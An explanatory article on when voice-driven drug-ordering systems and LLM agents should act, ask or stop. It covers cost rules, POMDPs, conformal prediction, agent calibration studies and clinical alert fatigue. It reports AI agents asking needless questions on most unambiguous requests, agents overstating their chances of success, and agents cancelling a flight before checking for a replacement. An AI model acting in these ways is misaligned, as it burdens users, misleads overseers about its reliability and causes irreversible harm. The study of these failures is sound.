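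To test how much of a direct-audio model's work still passes through words, Billa erased the parts of two models' internal data that predicted the transcript. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while erasing random data of the same size usually did much less harm. This shows that the models need that data, but perhaps not only for understanding speech. Guessing among four news topics would give 25 percent accuracy, so a score near zero suggests that the models could no longer write a usable answer.

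Billa also converted the internal data of one of these models, Ultravox, into text and gave that text to a separate copy of its language model. On news topics, the copy gave nearly the same answers as Ultravox. On common-sense questions, the copy was right 33 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Ultravox, so Ultravox was using more than the readable text.

### Losing the text that people can check

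That internal text is also a poor substitute for a transcript. When the speaker said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the text from Ultravox read "the House of Commons in July". Someone checking a drug order needs the exact name and dose, and a paraphrase like this could easily lose them.

A written transcript also helps developers find the stage that failed. "Feet down" shows that the recogniser misheard the command. When the direct-audio model in the same study replaced "rap" with "rock", nothing in its output showed whether it had misheard the word or understood it and then filled in the wrong value, and these two faults need different repairs.

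A designer can run an ordinary speech recogniser alongside the direct-audio model to produce a transcript. The transcript is useful for comparison, but the model doesn't act on it, so the two can disagree. The transcript may correctly read "hydroxyzine" while the model orders hydralazine, or the transcript may be wrong and the order right. Software should therefore compare the transcript with the order before placing it, and the hospital should keep the audio, because it is the only evidence unaltered by either system.

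## When to act, when to ask and when to stop

A pipeline that has several candidates for a drug name can order the most probable one, ask the doctor, or place no order and leave the decision to someone else. The best choice depends on how probable each candidate is and how bad each mistake would be.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that an order is wrong, L the cost of a wrong order, and q the cost of a question in time and annoyance. Acting at once costs p × L on average. If the answer always settles which drug the doctor wanted, asking costs q and leaves no error. Asking is therefore better when:

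p × L > q, or equivalently L / q > 1 / p

In the example of drugs C and R, the patient's record raised the probability of R to 84 percent when the system received both candidates. The system would order R, with a 16 percent chance (186/1,186) of being wrong. Asking is better if a wrong drug is more than 1,186/186 ≈ 6.4 times as bad as a question, which is true of almost any drug.

A system that received only "start C" and assigns it a 99 percent probability of being correct would order C, unless ordering a wrong drug is more than 100 times as bad as asking a question, in which case it would ask. The table also includes a system that received only "C" but has the recogniser's error rate for that name.

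| What the system received | Order it would place | Chance of error it calculates | It asks if a wrong drug costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both candidates with scores | R | 16% | 6.4 questions |
| Only "C", with known error rates | C | 5% | 20 questions |
| Only "C", treated as 99% certain | C | 1% | 100 questions |

Suppose ordering the wrong drug is as bad as asking 50 questions. The first two systems ask, but the third orders C because it calculates an average loss of half a question. Given all the evidence, C has an 84 percent chance of being wrong, so the average loss is 42 questions. All three systems follow the same rule, but the third applies it after the recogniser has deleted R. A stricter threshold would make the third system ask about this order, but also about thousands of orders in which the doctor clearly said "C".

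### When the answer doesn't settle the matter

A doctor may miss the error in a read-back, or the system may mishear the reply. If asking corrects only a share s of wrong orders, it is worthwhile when p × s × L > q.

Mishearing a "yes" or "no" has little effect on the threshold for ordering R. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that a commercial telephone system accepted a wrong reading of 1.8 percent of replies to yes/no questions. That error alone would raise the threshold from 6.4 to 6.5 questions. Failed repairs would raise it much more, to between 17 and 27 questions, because the voice agents that Ray and Barres tested repaired only 24 to 37 percent of the wrong values they checked.

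A question can also spoil a right order. If it does so for a share f of them, asking pays only when:

p × s × L > q + (1 − p) × f × L

Suppose the system mishears 1.8 percent of replies and switches to the other drug whenever it hears "no". Asking does more harm than good if the order had less than a 1.8 percent chance of being wrong, even if asking takes no time or effort. It is safer for the system to ask again after a "no" than to switch drugs.

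*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found a similar trade-off when a second model interrupted agents to correct them. Agents that usually succeeded did worse, sometimes drastically, while agents that often failed gained about 1 to 3 percentage points. The paper recommends running a small pilot to measure both effects before deploying such a system.

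Some questions are hard to answer because they assume something the system got wrong earlier. In one of Williams' examples, a flight-booking system asked for a caller's full name and misrecognized the reply as "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller wanted Athens in Georgia or in Greece. The caller said "neither", got the same question, answered "Georgia", and had to start over. Asking "Hydroxyzine or hydralazine?" creates the same problem if the doctor named a third drug, so the system has to accept "neither" as an answer.

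Stopping is sometimes better than either acting or asking. Suppose a question costs 1, a wrong drug costs 100, and handing the order to a pharmacist, who always finds the right drug, costs 8. For the order with a 16 percent chance of error, the average costs are:

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Order R | 16 |
| Ask, if the answer always settles the matter | 1 |
| Ask, if a question corrects 30 percent of errors | 12 |
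| Stop and hand the order to the pharmacist | 8 |

The system should ask the user when its questions usually work and stop when they usually fail. The risk of failure is also a good reason to limit attempts, since a system that has misheard a name twice may well mishear it again.

### Keeping a probability for every possible goal

Long before language-model agents, researchers built telephone systems that weighed acting against asking at every turn. Many used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of making a series of decisions without seeing the true state of the world. In a phone call, the hidden state includes what the caller wants. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe how such a system works:

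1. The recogniser returns an N-best list of what the caller may have said.
2. The system updates the probability of every possible goal. These probabilities make up its "belief state".
3. It chooses the next action from the whole belief state, using a policy that developers have trained with rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones.

If the caller's goal stays the same, the system can apply Bayes' rule again, using the old probability of each goal as the prior. For the blurred call, before anyone looks at the patient's record, R has a probability of 10 percent. Suppose the doctor repeats the name and the sound again favours R by 20 to 1. The odds become 20/186 × 20 ≈ 2.2, which puts R at 68 percent. A third repetition brings it to 98 percent. A system that keeps only the top answer would get "C" all three times, so it would not switch to R.

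According to Young and colleagues, one of the method's main advantages is that a caller who keeps repeating something will eventually be understood, as long as the right candidate keeps appearing in the list. But the calculation treats the three attempts as independent evidence, and repeating a name often produces the same error.

Williams describes a test with simulated callers who wanted to travel between three cities. A system earned 10 points for the right ticket, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 1 for each question. A wrong ticket was 20 points worse than a right one, so by the basic rule the system should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 5 percent. The POMDP system scored higher than one that tracked a single guess about the caller's goal, and its lead grew as recognition errors became more common.

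Even this toy problem had 1,944 possible states. According to Young and colleagues, a moderately sized real system can easily have more than 10 billion, far too many for an exact calculation. Designers therefore keep only the most probable goals or track each detail separately. Tracking details separately can lose the links between them, as a confusion network does.

Language-model agents mostly don't keep a belief state. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that classical POMDP methods need an explicit model of how the world changes and how observations arise from it. A language model has no such model. Its picture of the situation lies in its parameters and the text of the conversation, so there is no list of probabilities to update. Its actions are also much more varied, and it may be wrong about its own reasoning, which the classical methods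 don't normally consider.

A drug order probably doesn't need a full POMDP. Ordinary software outside the language model could store a few candidate names with their probabilities, update the probabilities after each reply, and apply the cost rule.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed success rate

The cost rule requires reliable probabilities, but a recogniser's raw scores are often badly calibrated. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can work with such scores. It produces a set of candidates that contains the right answer at least as often as the designer specifies, for example 95 percent of the time.

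Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that follow instructions. A robot might receive the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. Applied to drug orders, the method would go as follows:

1. Collect 400 spoken orders and establish the right drug for each.
2. For each order, subtract the system's score for the right drug from 1. A high result means that the system did badly.
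3. Sort the results from low to high and take the 381st (0.95 × 401, rounded up). Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For each new order, keep every drug with a score of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

If the set contains only one drug, the system orders it; otherwise it asks. With R at 84 percent and C at 16 percent, both drugs stay in the set, so the system asks. In the robot tests, this approach needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

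The guarantee assumes that new orders statistically resemble the calibration orders, so a different ward, unfamiliar accents or an updated recogniser can invalidate it. It also assumes that the person who answers chooses correctly and that the candidates include the right one. Ren and colleagues add "an option not listed here" to satisfy that last assumption.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average. In the earlier example of 18,700 calls, a set that always contains only C is right for 99.5 percent of them, but wrong for all 100 patients who need R. A hospital could calibrate the sets for rare drugs separately, but a useful 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 calibration orders for each group.

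The basic guarantee doesn't cover tasks with several steps, where an agent's earlier actions affect the situations it meets later. If each of ten steps has a 1 percent chance of excluding the right option, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 10 percent. Ren and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole tasks, using the lowest score that the right action received at any step. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later robot planner, does essentially the same. Calibrating this way tends to make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often.

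### Which estimates predict an agent's failure

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and sorted the methods by the source of the uncertainty, how they estimate it, and the stage of the pipeline. The source affects what the agent should do. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. If a fact is missing, it should search, and if a tool is unreliable, it should check against another source. If the trouble began with an error several steps earlier, the agent may have to go back. The agent can't tell which of these applies from one overall confidence score.

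They also tested whether agents can predict their own success. After each step, an agent stated its confidence in that step and its estimated chance of completing the whole task. For comparison, a simple program predicted success from the step number alone. The scores below measure how well each estimate ranks successful runs above failed ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Step confidences multiplied together | Step number alone |
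|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require a search, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Simulated household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The step number worked well on household tasks because failing agents tended to continue towards the 50-step limit, while successful ones finished early. Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the search questions, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its runs better than the step number did, but its estimates were much too high. Developers therefore can't assume that an estimate that works for one agent and task will work for another.

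All four combinations of model and task showed overconfidence late in the run. In household runs that contained an error, the first error came a fifth to a third of the way through. The models' confidence in that step averaged about 0.85, yet only 8 to 10 percent of these runs succeeded. The tasks didn't involve speech, and three of the four models were fairly small, so the numbers may not apply to a voice-ordering system.

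Better calibration didn't necessarily help. After recalibration, the calibration error in Llama's estimates fell to almost zero, but the ranking score was still only 0.50. The corrected estimates gave practically every moment the same 11 percent chance of success, which is accurate on average but can't help anyone decide when to intervene.

### Why the same risk can call for different actions

Suppose two orders each have a 16 percent chance of being wrong. One doctor is still on the line, while the other left a voicemail and is now in surgery. Asking makes sense in the first case, but in the second it may be better to stop and call a pharmacist. The probability of error is the same, so the system also has to estimate how much each action would help:

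advantage of asking = expected outcome if the system asks − expected outcome if it acts

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs in the same household simulation up to a certain point, then tried three options: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where a program predicted a failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent, so risk alone gave little indication of which to choose. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

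The team then trained the same kind of program to predict the value of handing over instead of the risk of failure, and the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. These tests used an ideal expert, but the approach also helped with a real one, GPT-5.4. On 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35 percent of the tasks and succeeded on 45 percent, while one that relied on failure risk handed over 48 percent and succeeded on 37 percent. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the benefit depends on how much an intervention can change.

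### The cost of too many questions

Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found that the models it studied asked needless questions on 82 to 93 percent of unambiguous requests. For example, an agent might ask which draft the user means when the context already makes that clear.

A fair test therefore has to penalise both mistakes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for instance because two records contradict each other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair completely right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50 percent. How well a model did the tasks themselves did little to predict whether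 it held back at the right times. Newer models may do better, but this result gives little reason to expect that general progress alone will solve the problem.

Hospitals have long experience with software that interrupts too often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87 percent. It also describes a medical centre whose new system averaged 48 alerts per admission. A later check of those alerts judged 92 percent clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to issue 75 percent fewer alerts.

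Overriding alerts can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians may then miss the alerts that could prevent harm. In the decision rule, needless questions reduce s, the share of errors that a question corrects. If s falls from 90 to 45 percent, a wrong drug has to do twice as much harm before asking is worthwhile. The drop applies to important questions too, because the doctor has stopped reading questions carefully.

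A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians ignored the alerts, though. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts, and for 650 of those 742 they selected a reason saying they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have clicked the most convenient option, but all three actions are sensible responses to a warning.

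More specific alerts can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The rate was 60 percent for patients with a previous record of such a painkiller and 4 percent for the others. Perhaps prescribers saw less reason to worry about a drug the patient had already taken. A voice agent could similarly ask less often about a routine refill than about a drug that is new to the patient.

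### Stricter limits on dangerous and irreversible actions

Under the basic rule, a system should ask when the chance of error exceeds q / L, where q is the burden of asking one question and L is the harm from a wrong action. The threshold therefore already varies with the action. If turning on the wrong light is as bad as asking two questions, the system should ask only when the chance of error is above 50 percent. If giving the wrong drug is as bad as asking 1,000 questions, it should ask when the chance is above 0.1 percent.

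No confidence score in the tests so far comes close to separating a 0.1 percent risk from a 0.5 percent one. A hospital would need about 3,000 error-free test orders above a given score to show, with 95 percent confidence, that such orders are wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. Confirming every order for a dangerous drug is simpler and safer. To avoid trying its doctors' patience, the hospital can then stop asking them about actions that are harmless or easy to undo.

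A hospital can also forbid some actions, however confident the system is. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating and point out that it limits the damage even when confidence estimates are poor. NCC MERP's opposition to verbal orders for cancer drugs is an example from before AI. A less drastic option is to make mistakes reversible, such as by holding a spoken order until a pharmacist has reviewed it. This lowers L, so the system needs to ask less often.

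An agent has to check before it takes an action that can't be undone. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a customer's flight and only then found and reported that no suitable replacement was available, which left the customer without a flight. An agent that switches a patient from one drug to another should likewise confirm the new drug before it cancels the old one.
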